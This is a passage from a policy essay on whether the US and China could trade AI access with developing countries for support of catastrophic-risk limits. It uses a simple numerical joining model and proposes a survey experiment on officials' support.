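The United States and China have started larger programmes of their own. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies would propose the packages, and government agencies could support them with loans and guarantees. The order did not set aside a fixed sum for developing countries, and a country that borrows to buy a package is not receiving aid.

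The packages come with conditions meant to keep chips away from rivals and to win allies. Exporters have to follow American export controls, and the administration's AI Action Plan offered the technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Buyers do not have to support any limit on how capable AI may become. The arrangement is much closer to the exchange Amodei described in 2024 than to O'Keefe's.

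Three days after Trump's order, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China was willing to share its experience and products, particularly with the Global South. His proposal did not require countries to accept limits on catastrophic risks in return. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Vice-President Han Zheng again called for narrowing the digital divide.

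China's most tangible contribution so far may be its open-weight models, which governments can use without joining WAICO or any other group. Chatham House says countries face a difficult choice between these models and proprietary American systems. It also says the UN process cannot compete with two rival groupings, WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

Other countries have offers too. South Korea plans a global AI hub with international organisations and development banks. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative is building models in African languages and will price its services in local currencies. These programmes are small compared with the American and Chinese ones, but using them makes a country slightly less dependent on either frontier state and reduces what it could gain from a bargain with them.

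### Whether anyone wants to buy support

A government will offer other states access to AI in exchange for supporting a limit only if it wants the limit itself. According to China Daily, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of restraining it. While that remains its policy, the United States, which has the most to offer, has no reason to make such a deal, though a later government might.

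China says more about both safety and sharing AI, but it has not linked the two in its offers. It may value influence among developing states more than their agreement to catastrophic-risk limits. It could also reasonably doubt that such limits would bind the United States.

The governments that want more control have much less AI to offer. Finland and Norway led the September call, but neither hosts a developer of the most capable systems. They could pay for evaluators, electricity or inspections, which are among the safest forms of help, but they could not promise Kenya access to the best American model.

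The companies that could make such a promise are more interested in cooperation than Washington is. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech, together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and called for common standards for testing models. The companies partly control access to their models, and they could lower prices for developing countries without an act of Congress. But they would need their government's support to make that offer reliable. During the ban on foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic could not have kept a promise to give a Kenyan hospital access.

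Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns for limits on AI, wants every country to shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A developing state could do this without receiving anything from a frontier state. Malawi's market is too small for the threat to matter much, but India's is one of the largest for AI companies. India could help enforce a limit by making safety a condition of access to its customers, instead of supporting the limit in exchange for access to AI.

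### How free offers weaken the bargain

When a country can get more AI without accepting a limit, its outside option (A in the joining condition) rises. The state in the earlier example had A = 5, was promised access worth B = 10, and would join if it put the chance of delivery above 0.4. In the table below, the promised package stays the same while free or unconditional offers raise A.

| Outside option | What the bargain adds | Chance of delivery needed to join |
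|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Above 0.4 |
| 6 | 4 | Above 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | Above 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

Once unconditional offers provide three-fifths of what the bargain would have added, the bargain no longer works as an incentive. An American data centre on credit, a Chinese open model and a South Korean training scheme could together provide that much, even if none of the three governments meant to weaken a limit.

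The frontier states could respond by promising more. For the state with A = 8 to join at a delivery chance of 0.5, the package would have to be worth more than 12. Their earlier generosity would have raised the amount they now have to offer, and the larger package would probably include more that is dangerous to share.

Giving a state the same models that the bargain would offer weakens its incentive to join, but a gift that makes those models more useful can strengthen it. Suppose a donor pays for power lines and internet connections, which raise the value of the AI the country already has from 5 to 6 and the value of the promised package from 10 to 13. The bargain now adds 7 instead of 5, and the state will join if the chance of delivery is above 0.29.

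It makes sense to begin with connectivity, energy and skills, the gaps that the Group of 77 and the South Centre complained about most. These are comparatively safe to provide, and countries that have them will get more out of permitted AI later. Those countries would also get more out of forbidden AI, so the argument is weaker for a country that could soon attempt a large training run.

### The case for giving first

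Stauffacher wants developing states to get access early because he thinks they have heard too many promises. A government that remembers that climate money arrived late may have little trust in the next offer. Delivering part of the offer before asking for support could raise p, the state's estimate of the chance that the rest will arrive.

Suppose p starts at 0.3 and A at 5. The state will not join, because it needs p above 0.4. A frontier state then gives it useful AI tools for its clinics, without conditions. These raise A to 6, so the state now needs p above 0.5.

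If the gift convinces the state that p is 0.6, the state joins, and giving first has worked. If the state's estimate of p rises only to 0.45, it stays out. That estimate would have been enough before the gift, but the gift raised the level of trust the state needs to join.

Early delivery is therefore most useful where distrust is the main obstacle and the early gift is small compared with the promised package. It also has to come from the country making the promise. A Chinese model that works well in Nairobi gives Kenya no reason to trust an American promise, though it does improve Kenya's alternative to an American deal. The many separate offers of 2025 and 2026 could likewise improve every developing state's alternative to a deal without giving any of them more reason to trust the promises in it.

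Canada's reactor for India shows the risk of starting with something the supplier can't take back. A safer sequence for AI would start with evaluators, electricity and single-purpose tools, and hold back large chip clusters until the recipient had accepted inspections. The supplier could also announce at the start that later deliveries would depend on the recipient's support for a limit. If it added that condition after the country had come to rely on the gifts, the country would have good reason to feel trapped.

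### How to find out what access would change

Public statements are a poor guide to what a government would accept in private. A diplomat who wants access has no reason to reveal that her country would support a limit without it, and little reason to demand something in return for supporting a limit that nobody has formally proposed. The events of 2026 could therefore mean that developing states would support limits in exchange for little, or that the real bargaining has not begun.

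An experiment could separate the two more directly. Researchers could describe the same strict limit to officials in several developing countries and vary only the offer, at random:

1. One group reads about the limit alone.
2. Another reads that its country will receive AI access whether or not it supports the limit.
3. Another reads that its country will receive the same access only if it supports the limit.
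4. Another reads that its country will have a vote on where the limit is set, but no extra access.

If support were higher in the third group than in the second, conditions would be increasing support. If it were higher in the second group than in the first, generosity alone would increase support, as Stauffacher expects. A large effect in the fourth group would suggest that the complaints from Kenya and Malaysia about who decides deserve more attention than the price of subscriptions.

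Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups would take roughly 400 people in each, or about 1,600 in all. Recruiting that many senior officials would be hard, but legislators, civil servants and members of the public could take part. Their answers would not predict a treaty vote exactly, because a government must also consider its allies, lenders and trading partners. The researchers should also vary the limit, because people may support testing before release without asking for anything in return but still want a great deal for giving up the right to build.
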